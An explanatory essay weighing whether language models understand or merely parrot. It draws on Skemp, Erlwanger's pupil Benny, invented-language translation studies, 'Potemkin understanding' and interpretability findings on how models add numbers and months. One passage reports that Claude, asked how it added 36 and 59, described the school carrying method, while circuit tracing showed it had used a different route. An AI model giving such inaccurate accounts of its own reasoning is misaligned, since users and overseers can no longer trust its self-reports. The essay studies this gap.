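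Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor can memorise the route from her lodgings to the office and walk it perfectly, but one wrong turn leaves her lost. If she has built a mental map, she can find routes she has never walked, notice when she has gone wrong and correct herself. He admits that learning rules, like memorising a route, is often easier and gives right answers sooner. A page of correct answers to routine questions is therefore weak evidence of which kind of understanding a pupil has.

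Stanley Erlwanger's 1973 study of a pupil called Benny shows how misleading such a page can be. Benny, who was twelve, was working through an individual mathematics programme in which his exercises were marked against an answer key and he moved on once he scored about 80%. His teacher thought he was doing well, but when Erlwanger interviewed him, he found that Benny had rules of his own. To multiply .7 by .5, Benny multiplied 7 by 5, counted the two decimal places and wrote .35, which is right. He used the same rule to add .3 and .4, adding 3 and 4 to get 7, counting two decimal places and writing .07. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a point, so both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5.

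Benny could explain all this, and he applied his rules confidently to new cases. But he didn't notice that .07 is smaller than either of the numbers he had added. When his answer didn't match the key, he concluded that several answers were right and that the key accepted only one. He thought mathematics was a collection of arbitrary rules that somebody had invented. His reasons were wrong, and he would not have learned that from more practice of the same kind.

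### The cases compared

| Case | New cases | Explaining | Transfer to another task | Noticing own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | Yes, by stipulation | Yes, in Chinese; the man can't | As far as the rules go | As far as the rules go; the man can't |
| Block's machine | None; every reply is stored | Only stored explanations | None | Only stored corrections |
| Deep Blue | Yes | No | No | Deeper search can change its choice |
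| AlphaZero | Yes | No; people had to extract the ideas | No; each game needs a new network | Search can overrule the network |
| AlphaFold | Yes, but often misses the effect of a mutation | No | Limited | Estimates its own reliability |
| Clever Hans | Yes, if a visible questioner knows the answer | No | To any subject, on the same condition | No |
| Alex | Yes | No | Some, as with "none" | Little evidence |
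| Pupil with rules only | Yes, where the rule applies | States the rule but not the reason | Little | Rarely |
| Pupil who knows why | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Benny | Yes, often wrongly | Yes, with false reasons | Too freely | No |

No single ranking fits all four columns, even within one subject, where the comparison is fairest. A calculator adds .3 and .4 correctly but can't explain the answer, whereas Benny gives his reasons and gets .07. AlphaZero finds chess moves that grandmasters miss, but the grandmasters can explain their own moves.

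The table doesn't rule out a single scale. One could weight each ability and add up the results, though the weights would then decide most of the difficult cases. The table also doesn't refute the view that only one column, such as the ability to give true reasons, is about understanding and that the others describe useful skills. The two imagined machines are weaker evidence than the other cases because their entries follow from how the stories were set up. They show only that the abilities could conceivably occur separately. Hans, Benny and AlphaZero are real examples of this.

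A single scale seems natural because, in people, the four abilities often go together. This may be because, as in Skemp's town, the same mental map lets the visitor find a new route, describe it to somebody else and realise that she is lost. A teacher who hears a good explanation can therefore reasonably expect the pupil to cope with an unfamiliar problem. Expecting the same of a system that acquired its abilities in another way requires separate evidence.

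## Experiments that separate repetition from rule-following

Pepperberg could test Alex on unfamiliar objects because she had trained him herself. Nobody knows in the same detail what is in the trillions of words used to train a large language model, so a question that looks new may already appear there. Researchers therefore design tasks in which the familiar answer is wrong.

### Making the familiar answer wrong

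Suppose somebody asks a model to add the base-nine numbers 48 and 36. In base nine, we carry at nine instead of ten. Eight and six make fourteen, which is one nine and five ones, so we write 5 and carry 1. Four, three and one make 8, so the answer is 85. But almost every text that contains "48 + 36" gives the answer as 84. A model that answers 84 has probably followed that familiar pattern, but the pattern can't explain why a model would answer 85 and keep getting such sums right.

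In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 sums in unusual number bases, and it did much worse than on ordinary sums. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, makes smaller changes to school word problems. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that models' scores varied when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the problem included an irrelevant remark. If a question asks the price of ten pencils, for example, mentioning that three are blue shouldn't change the answer. Zhang also cites work by Dziri and colleagues, who found that models solved multi-step problems mainly when the same chains of steps were common in the training data. That is roughly what you would expect from a system that lightly recombines stored examples.

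These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The altered tests also become less useful once they are public, because their questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data. A good score then no longer rules out repetition, so a researcher who wants to run the experiment again has to invent a new rule.

### Invented languages without examples

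Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) targeted the strong parrot hypothesis in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They invented sets of rules for fictional languages, described the languages to several models in ordinary English, and asked for text in them without giving any example of a correct output. The languages use letter pairs, grammar and symbols in ways that are rare or unknown in real text.

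The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and two configurations of Qwen3, one that writes out its working before answering ("thinking") and one that doesn't. Llama 3 was a base model, so it was the closest of these to a pure language model. Each of the five configurations produced 50 separate outputs for each of seven rules, which fell into three families, for a total of 1,750 outputs. Most rules came in three wordings, in case a model was sensitive to phrasing. None of the models was among the strongest available in 2026.

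The story tasks compare three prompts. The first asks for an ordinary English story of about twenty sentences. The second asks for an English story but includes a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. Words in a prompt tend to turn up in the reply, so a model might use the rare pairs merely because it has just seen them. If so, the two prompts that contain the list should produce stories with about the same share of rare pairs. The table shows what percentage of the letter pairs in the median output came from the list.

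| Model | Ordinary story | English story, list shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, not thinking | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the last two rows, the researchers had only raw outputs, which may contain English comments that lower the percentage. Llama's slight increase from the second prompt to the third could be due to chance. In the other four rows, showing the list alone had a small effect, while telling the model to use it had a large one.

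This is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts differed in other ways, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge, and the request for an English story has an obvious, familiar continuation. A system could produce much the same table simply by writing English whenever a prompt asks for English and otherwise reusing odd strings from the prompt.

The verb tasks are harder to explain that way. The model has to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending -qw, so that "she cooked the rice" might become "she cooked boilqw the rice". In a stricter version, the added verb must be unrelated in meaning to the main one, as in "she cooked voteqw the rice". Neighbouring verbs in real text are usually related, so the stricter instruction goes against a strong tendency. All five configurations produced at least some double verbs, and under the stricter instruction all five chose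 pairs that were less similar in meaning, although fewer of the verbs had the right ending. The prompt does not list verbs unrelated to "cook", so a model has to use what it has learned about which verbs are similar to pick one that is not.

The translation tasks are the hardest, and they have answer keys. In one, the model is given the grammar of two invented languages, Language A and Language B, and has to translate a short text from A into B. Both languages mark tense with the endings -qw, -jx and -kz, which mean past, present and future in Language A but future, past and present in Language B. The root "qto" means "smile" in both, so "smiled" is "qtoqw" in Language A and "qtojx" in Language B. A model that copies "qtoqw" into its translation has written "will smile". Language B also puts the verb before the object instead of after it, and it describes relatives with a metaphor of time.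 Mary's mother, "Marypq-gvijw" in Language A, becomes "px-mqi-Mary", or "she before Mary".

In the other translation task, the model has to write in digits and punctuation. The prompt spells out the digits as words, so there is nothing in it to copy. The English text is "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The correct translation is

354075608095!-3408607095#-

Zero separates the words. In 354, the 3 is a pronoun, the 5 makes it female and the 4 makes it possessive, which gives "her". In 756, the 7 means "father", the 5 changes it to "mother" and the 6 makes it possessive. The 8 means "cat". In 95!, the 9 is the verb "to be", the 5 here marks the past tense and the exclamation mark stands for a positive feeling.

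The researchers scored each output from 0 to 1 by how many short character sequences it shared with the answer. On the digit task, Qwen with thinking had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored 0. On the letter task, all five configurations came closer to the answer than random strings did, but a model could achieve that by copying "Mary" and the verb roots from the text in Language A. However, some outputs in both tasks matched the answer exactly. The digit answer is 26 characters long and uses 11 different symbols, so a random string of those symbols would match it about once in 10^27 attempts.

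Qwen's results also show that a failure can mislead. Without thinking, the same network did no better than GPT-4o on the digit task. If the researchers had tested only that setting, they might have concluded that Qwen could hardly follow the rules at all, but it could follow them when it wrote out its steps. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue for a related reason that the parrot label no longer fits models trained to reason. These models can use their own intermediate text to test an approach and correct it, which a parrot can't do with its utterances, although Kempt and Lavie still consider such reasoning brittle.

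### What a single exact translation refutes

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only an existence proof. The strong parrot hypothesis covers everything a language model does, so one output that surface regularities can't explain is enough to refute it. Most models failed the digit task, but that doesn't affect the argument. Nor does it matter here how often models follow such rules, whether they reason, or whether their understanding is anything like a person's.

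The proof depends on ruling out surface patterns in the training text as an explanation. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, which appeared a few times in texts about embroidery software and email links. They also used the collections to predict each next token from the tokens just before it. In 12 attempts on the two translation tasks, the most likely token belonged to the correct answer only once, and it was never the correct next token. However, GPT-4o's training data are not public, and during early testing ChatGPT seemed to recall a fragment of one of the rules weeks later. The researchers think it very unlikely that leaked test material explains their results, but they can't rule it out.

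A model may have learned to apply a list of substitutions from the many ciphers and grammar exercises presumably in its training data. Even so, "replace each item with whatever the prompt assigns to it" is a general procedure rather than a regularity about which words occur together, so anyone who calls it a familiar pattern has given up the strong hypothesis. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates surface patterns from abstract ones, and that one could describe everything in their study as pattern matching.

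The evidence is weakest for Llama, the system closest to the pure language models that Bender and Koller had in mind. Zimmerman and colleagues consider the strong hypothesis inadequate even for base models. But Llama scored 0 on the digit task, its story result may be due to chance, and it could have beaten random strings on the letter task by copying. The remaining evidence, from the verb tasks, supports their claim, but the case against the strong hypothesis is much more convincing for models with further training.

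The study also shows that these models differ from a calculator, which can't add hours and minutes until an engineer builds in the rule. The models needed only a description in ordinary English. Searle would not accept this as evidence of understanding, but the man in his Chinese room can follow the rule book only because he understands English. Someone who denies that Qwen understands English has to explain how else it can act on an English description it has never encountered before. They could answer that it follows a formal procedure, but that procedure would have to cover a great deal of English.

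### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question whether we can expect a language model that follows an unfamiliar rule to manage related tasks too, as a teacher would expect of a pupil. They start from why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people make only a few of these mistakes, and make them consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, those questions may miss the problem.

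Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that maps a string to 1 if the string is a correct use of the concept under that interpretation, and to 0 otherwise. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its f matches f* on every question in the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

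The researchers used the ability to define a concept as their keystone. They asked seven models, all from early 2025 or before, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to apply it by judging whether examples were genuine, producing examples that met given conditions, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Some of the poems the models judged came from competitions held after their training data ended.

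The models failed 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. The rates for producing examples ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. The reported failure rate for judging examples was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models were wrong in about 27% of cases. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the lines rhymed, it said that they didn't.

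The researchers then tested whether such failures come from a consistent misconception. They had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, did so in only about 2%, but it failed to apply concepts about as often as the other models. That makes it more like Benny, who used his mistaken rules consistently, while GPT-4o often had no consistent rule.

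The argument assumes that anyone who can define a concept can use it, which is doubtful. Skemp's pupils could state the rule for the area of a rectangle but still misapplied it. To address a related worry, Mancoridis and colleagues added several correct judgements to the keystone, but this improved the models' performance on further questions only modestly. They also argue, from examples of the models' failures, that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. Testing people on the same tasks would have given better evidence. The formal definition also requires f to be right about every string, so one careless slip counts as misunderstanding, and few teachers would meet that standard.

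The results fit the idea that models partly parrot. Definitions of "slant rhyme" are easy to find, so a model can repeat or lightly recombine one, but it can't do that when judging a poem written after its training ended. Repetition alone, however, wouldn't let models judge examples correctly nearly three times out of four, or meet new conditions in 60% of cases. A model may therefore have recited its definition and still have some ability to apply the concept.

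### Stating a procedure and carrying it out

Zhang describes the same kind of gap within a single calculation. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is greater and that the difference is 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. A pocket calculator would subtract the numbers correctly but could not explain how to compare them. Dennett calls the calculator's kind of success "competence without comprehension", and Zhang reverses the phrase to describe language models as having comprehension without competence.

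The explanation may not show comprehension. Zhang thinks it does, because we normally judge people's understanding by how well they explain things. But school textbooks teach the method for comparing decimals, so the explanation may be the part the model parroted. If understanding requires a grasp of reasons, a model that explains the method and then doesn't follow it has shown little sign of understanding. "Explanation without execution", a phrase Zhang also uses, might have been a less misleading title.

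Zhang argues that the gap follows from how language models are built and trained. One of Zhang's three reasons is that a model learns a token's vector from all the contexts in which the token occurs, so "9.11" carries associations with dates and software versions. LLaMA2-7B-chat completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "date" and "tragedy", but completed "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Such associations could plausibly cause errors, but LLaMA2 is a much older model from another company, and its associations don't show why Claude made the mistake.

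Zhang also argues that the parts of the network that have to produce the result can't multiply exactly. They compute functions made of straight pieces, which can approximate x × y but never equal it everywhere, so Zhang concludes that training fills them with memorised answers. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An adder doesn't need a formula that works for all numbers, because it repeats one small step for every column, and Zhang doesn't show that a network can't learn something similar for multiplication.

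Finally, Zhang says that training on next-token prediction provides no mechanism for a procedure the model can state to guide what it does. The decimal example is evidence against the strongest reading of this claim. While explaining the method, Claude used the same two numbers as an illustration and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. It could carry out the procedure when it wrote out the steps, but didn't use it when asked only for the answer. Qwen's exact translations also show that a stated rule can guide a model's output, at least when the rule is in the prompt and the model has had further training.

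Zhang limits the analysis to models that use no external tools and don't write out their reasoning. This is a large restriction, because Li and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, proved that a model that writes T intermediate steps can in principle solve any problem that a logic circuit with about T components can solve. Zhang regards such steps as working around the weakness without fixing it. But we don't usually say that a person who needs paper to multiply can't multiply.

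### A thousand moves without a slip

The most public dispute about execution concerned *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple researchers. They gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move. They could solve the puzzle with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of discs increased. Many people took this as proof that the models had never been following a procedure.

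A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A solver that knows the procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish three discs without an error in over 99% of attempts, ten discs in about 36%, and fifteen discs practically never. A collapse in accuracy on larger stacks therefore can't by itself show that a model has no procedure, because a small, constant error rate per move has the same effect.

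In a reply, Opus and Lawsen (2025) asked models for a program that would print the moves, rather than for the moves themselves, and the models did much better. The program is a few lines long, however many discs there are. To move n discs, it moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the failed lists that the models lack access to the procedure, but it doesn't show that they understand it. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could print the program by parroting. Zhang cites the reply to support the split between instruction and execution, since the models could write the procedure but needed another system to run it. Both readings fit the result. A puzzle with newly invented rules would be more informative, because a model that wrote a working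 program for it could not have copied the program.

### What right and wrong answers can rule out

Most of these studies' results are compatible, though they may seem to contradict one another. An exact translation into an invented language is good evidence that not everything a language model does comes from surface regularities. The same model could also fail as GPT-4o did with its rhyme, which shows that a model can define a concept or state a procedure without having mastered it.

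An answer is limited evidence of the process that produced it. Claude's mistake in comparing 9.11 with 9.9 could come from weak arithmetic or from treating the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. GPT-4o mentioned software versions when it made the same mistake, but a model's account of its own error is not very reliable evidence either.

Right answers can be just as ambiguous. A model could do the digit task almost word by word because the answer follows English word order, even though this looks like the more impressive of the two translations. It could get "his cat's father" right without keeping track of who is whose father. The letter task uses more familiar symbols, but it requires a model to reorder the sentence and replace "mother" with a relation in time. So the models' greater difficulty with digits may have had more to do with the strange symbols than with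 the grammar.

The base-nine sum has the same problem. A model could get 85 from 48 + 36 by carrying at nine, or by converting the numbers to base ten, adding 44 and 33 to get 77, and converting the result back. Both methods always give the same answer, so we couldn't tell from any list of correct sums which one the model had used.

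## What is found inside models when they add

The two ways of working out 48 + 36 in base nine differ only in the steps between the question and the answer, so we have to look at those steps to know which one a model used. A developer can read every number in a language model's network while it runs, whereas nobody can examine a pupil's or a parrot's brain that completely. But there are billions of these numbers, and they are unlabelled. Addition is a convenient place to start because we know which answers are right and can list several methods in advance.

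### How researchers read a network

Most neurons, the small computing units in each layer of a model, respond to many unrelated things. Researchers think this is because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. They therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that stand for something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model received a picture of the bridge or a text that mentioned it in any language. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

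This second test matters because a feature could accompany a topic without affecting what the model writes. The probes that found chess concepts in AlphaZero left that possibility open. If changing the feature changes the output in the expected way, the model is using it.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding out how features combine into circuits. The researchers build a replacement model by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. Only a few of the second network's units, or features, are active at a time, and they label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones, and draw the result as an attribution graph with features as points and influences as lines. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Pruning typically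 removes nine-tenths of the points and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. Tens of thousands of lines often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement, which may reach the same answer differently from the original. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token on only 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones. For any single prompt, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction. The method also treats the earlier words the network draws on at each step as given, and doesn't explain why it draws on them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

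Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California found in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A model that had only stored "Austin" as the usual continuation would probably not have done that. But the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both routes to produce "Austin".

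Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Such a case can show that a mechanism exists in a model, but not how often the model uses it.

### A network that stopped memorising

The first clear example of a learned procedure for adding came from a network much smaller than any chatbot. It learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number (the modulus), as the hours on a clock do at 12. Queloz and Beckmann recount how Power and colleagues, in work published in 2022, trained the network on a large table of examples. At first it seemed only to memorise them, because it did badly on sums outside the table. Then one of the researchers left the training running while on holiday, and returned to find that the network now got unseen sums right. It had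 also become simpler inside, because a compact circuit had replaced the memorised examples.

The same network was therefore something like a lookup table at one stage of training and followed a general procedure later. Anyone who tested it only on sums from the table would have seen no difference.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the procedure was. The network treats each number n as an angle on a circle. If the modulus is p, the angle is

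360° × n / p

and the network adds two numbers by adding their angles. Take 8 + 6 with a modulus of 12. The angle for 8 is 240° and the angle for 6 is 180°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, and 60° is the angle for 2. The reset at 12 needs no separate step, because going round the circle takes care of it. A network can add angles by multiplying, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

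It is harder to turn the angle back into a number. The network gives each possible answer c a score,

cos(360° × (a + b − c) / p)

which is highest when the angle for c matches the angle for the sum. In our example, the right answer scores 1, but 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them. It avoids this by using several circles on which the numbers turn at different speeds, and adding up the scores. Suppose there is a second circle on which every number turns five times as far.

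| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

The remaining answers score 0 or less. The fast circle separates 2 from its neighbours but scores 7 and 9 almost as high as 2, and the slow circle gives those two much lower scores. With both circles, the right answer leads by 1, compared with 0.13 with only one.

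The training table contained sums and their answers but no method, so the network can't have copied the method it uses. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a system trained on examples can only repeat or lightly recombine them. It isn't evidence about language models, though, because this network learned only modular addition.

### Heuristics and circles in larger models

Networks that learn to add don't always find an exact method. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network for five-digit addition that failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through one column after another. An electronic adder gets such sums right, but the network's method worked like column addition only until the chain of carries became too long.

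Findings about how large language models do arithmetic seemed at first to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3 uses a collection of heuristics, each active only for a limited range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that general-purpose models represent numbers on several circles at once, much as the small network did, even for ordinary addition.

The two findings can be reconciled. A neuron that responds only when a sum is odd follows a heuristic, since knowing that a sum is odd doesn't tell you what it is. But its response also indicates the sum's position on a circle with two places, and enough partial rules of this kind can together determine the answer exactly. Each unit of the electronic adder also does only part of the work, because it handles a single column. Whether a model has a general procedure for adding therefore depends more on whether its parts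 together cover every sum than on how simple each part is.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The parts can also be quite different in kind. According to Queloz and Beckmann, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway uses stored associations between sums and their answers to produce a rough estimate near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, since neither is enough alone.

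This works as long as the estimate isn't too far off. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and 92 is closer to 95 than to 85. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A pupil who forgets to carry would also answer 85, but a model that combines an estimate with a last digit could make this mistake without using a carrying procedure.

Calling this parroting would be misleading, even though the first pathway relies on stored examples. If the model had retrieved a stored answer to 36 + 59, the estimate of 92 would have been unnecessary. The second pathway is exact and works for any two whole numbers, because there are only a hundred pairs of last digits to learn. "General procedure" doesn't fit well either, since the rough pathway's estimate is not guaranteed to be close enough.

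Queloz and Beckmann report that when somebody asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens. The researchers who traced the computation found that the model had used a different method.

Claude probably describes carrying because many textbooks explain it, whereas hardly any text describes a machine that combines "near 92" with "ends in 5". If so, its explanation is closer to parroting than its addition is. Benny, the twelve-year-old with his own rules for decimals, described the rules he actually used. They were wrong, but his teacher could have learned from his explanations why he made mistakes. Claude describes a correct method of addition, but the reasons it gives had no part in producing its answer. That is a serious defect if understanding means grasping reasons.

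The comparison is slightly unfair to the model. The model answered the traced sum immediately. If someone had asked it to write out the ones, the carry and the tens, those steps could have guided the answer. People who are quick at mental arithmetic may also describe the school method when asked, even though they took a shortcut.

### Eight months after June

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model Meta released in 2024, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months on a circle with twelve positions. A natural guess was that Llama would add months by moving round that circle, as the small network did for modular addition.

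Asked for the month eight months after June, Llama converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. As with the base-nine sum, the right answer alone could not have shown which method Llama used, because moving round the circle of months would also give February.

The addition takes place mainly in one layer of the network, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that together produce the sum. These neurons represent a number n on several circles. On a circle with period T, the angle for n is 360° × n / T. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and aren't specific to the calendar. On the first four circles, the sum works out as follows.

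| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 6 | Angle for the sum | Sums from 2 to 24 with that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14 |

If the question asks about at most twelve months after December, no sum can exceed 24, so the circle with period 20 is enough to identify 14. But it can't separate sums that are 20 apart, such as 4 and 24. A circle with period 50 can, and it would be enough on its own if the network were perfectly precise. The smaller circles help separate neighbouring sums, because 13 and 14 are less than 4° apart on the largest circle but on opposite sides of the smallest. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model shifted some of its probability from the right answer to the neighbouring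 ones.

Each neuron multiplies two quantities that it reads from the network's activity. When the task was about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a quantity that depended mainly on the starting time by one that depended mainly on the number of hours to add. The network has learned small steps that it reuses for many problems, which Zhang's argument about memorised answers did not rule out.

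The neurons are the same for different subjects. Sixteen of the 28 matter for months and fifteen for weekdays. For hours the number is 26, with one outlying neuron that isn't among the 28. Feucht and colleagues tested how much depends on these neurons by setting their activity to zero, and then doing the same to all the others in that layer instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers questions that go forward by at most one full cycle.

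| Task | Network intact | The 28 neurons off | The rest of the layer's neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |

They also moved part of the network's activity from one question to another. When they put activity from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February" whatever the question was, about as reliably as it normally answers questions about months. In the other direction, activity from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of these cases and never gave a month. Activity from questions with the sums 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both correspond to September. This is strong evidence that, at that point in the network, the model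 represents the sum and hasn't yet converted it to a month.

In some of these cases, the model gave 114 instead of 14, and the researchers counted that as a success. This could happen because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. The researchers suggest that Llama never needs the hundreds digit when working with months. Like the binary adder with four columns, this circuit has a limited range.

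Llama's final answers are much less reliable than its addition circuit. It names the right month every time when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the answer goes past December, in questions that ask about up to 24 months. For example, it gets the month twenty months after October wrong, which is June. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activity from such failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30 for the October question, in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. The researchers did not study how the conversion works.

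The model's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. It got 81% of the plain questions right, but only 19% when the researchers asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, given the current month and the number of months left. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered this score too, so the model uses them for both wordings, but they can't help much if the rest of the network doesn't supply the right numbers or use their output.

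### A diagnosis instead of a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku also used an intermediate step in the preeclampsia example, which matters because arithmetic could be a special case, with exact rules that a network can discover. The model reached its answer, visual disturbances, through features for the disease. Those features also contributed to its second choice, protein in the urine, which is another sign of preeclampsia. Features for the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were active at the same time, so they could take over when the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features.

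This is better evidence of an internal model than the addition circuit is, at least if an internal model has to correspond to things in the world, because the intermediate states stand for diseases and their signs. But it is narrower, since an addition circuit can handle new combinations of numbers, while connections between preeclampsia and its symptoms don't help with malaria. So Queloz and Beckmann treat the diagnosis as grounds for trusting the model only on this type of case. A medical handbook also groups symptoms under diseases, and we don't say that the handbook understands them. A fairly simple database program could also go from the symptoms to the disease and on to a further symptom without anyone looking anything up, as the model did.

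### More than one circuit for a task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 has only one circuit for a particular task. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that could do the task with all others switched off. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

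The researchers found two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Both gave the right name every time. Only 96 connections belonged to both sets, which is close to the number expected by chance. With further searches, they found more such sets, including one with only three connections. None of those three was essential, because the researchers could exclude any one and still find another set that worked.

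When the researchers removed either set and left everything else switched on, the network chose the right name only about 46% of the time, no better than a coin toss, even though more than nine-tenths of the other set was still there. Perhaps the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or perhaps the rest of the network interferes when one set is missing. Either way, showing that a set of connections can do a task in isolation doesn't establish that the complete network does it that way.

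Nobody seems to have made the same search for Llama's addition circuit. Switching off its 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, which suggests that they matter in normal use. But 24% is still far above guessing, so other parts of the network must produce some right answers. If these neurons were inactive during a correct sum, that would therefore not show that the model had merely recalled the answer, because it might have worked it out elsewhere in the network.

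All these models are also small or old by the standards of 2026, and nobody can yet reverse-engineer one of the largest models in full. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the findings show what is possible, and that larger models should be able to form such procedures if small ones can. That seems reasonable, but a larger model also has more room for memorised answers. We can't infer from Llama's 28 neurons how a current model adds, let alone how it answers a legal question.

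### One label for a whole model

Even with these limits, the findings suggest that no single label fits everything a language model does. Claude adds by combining stored associations with an exact rule for the last digit. Its answer about Dallas came partly from a shortcut and partly from first identifying the state as Texas. Llama has a circuit that adds well, but its method for turning sums into months often fails. "Parrot" describes the stored associations and perhaps Claude's explanation of its sum, but not Llama's addition circuit.

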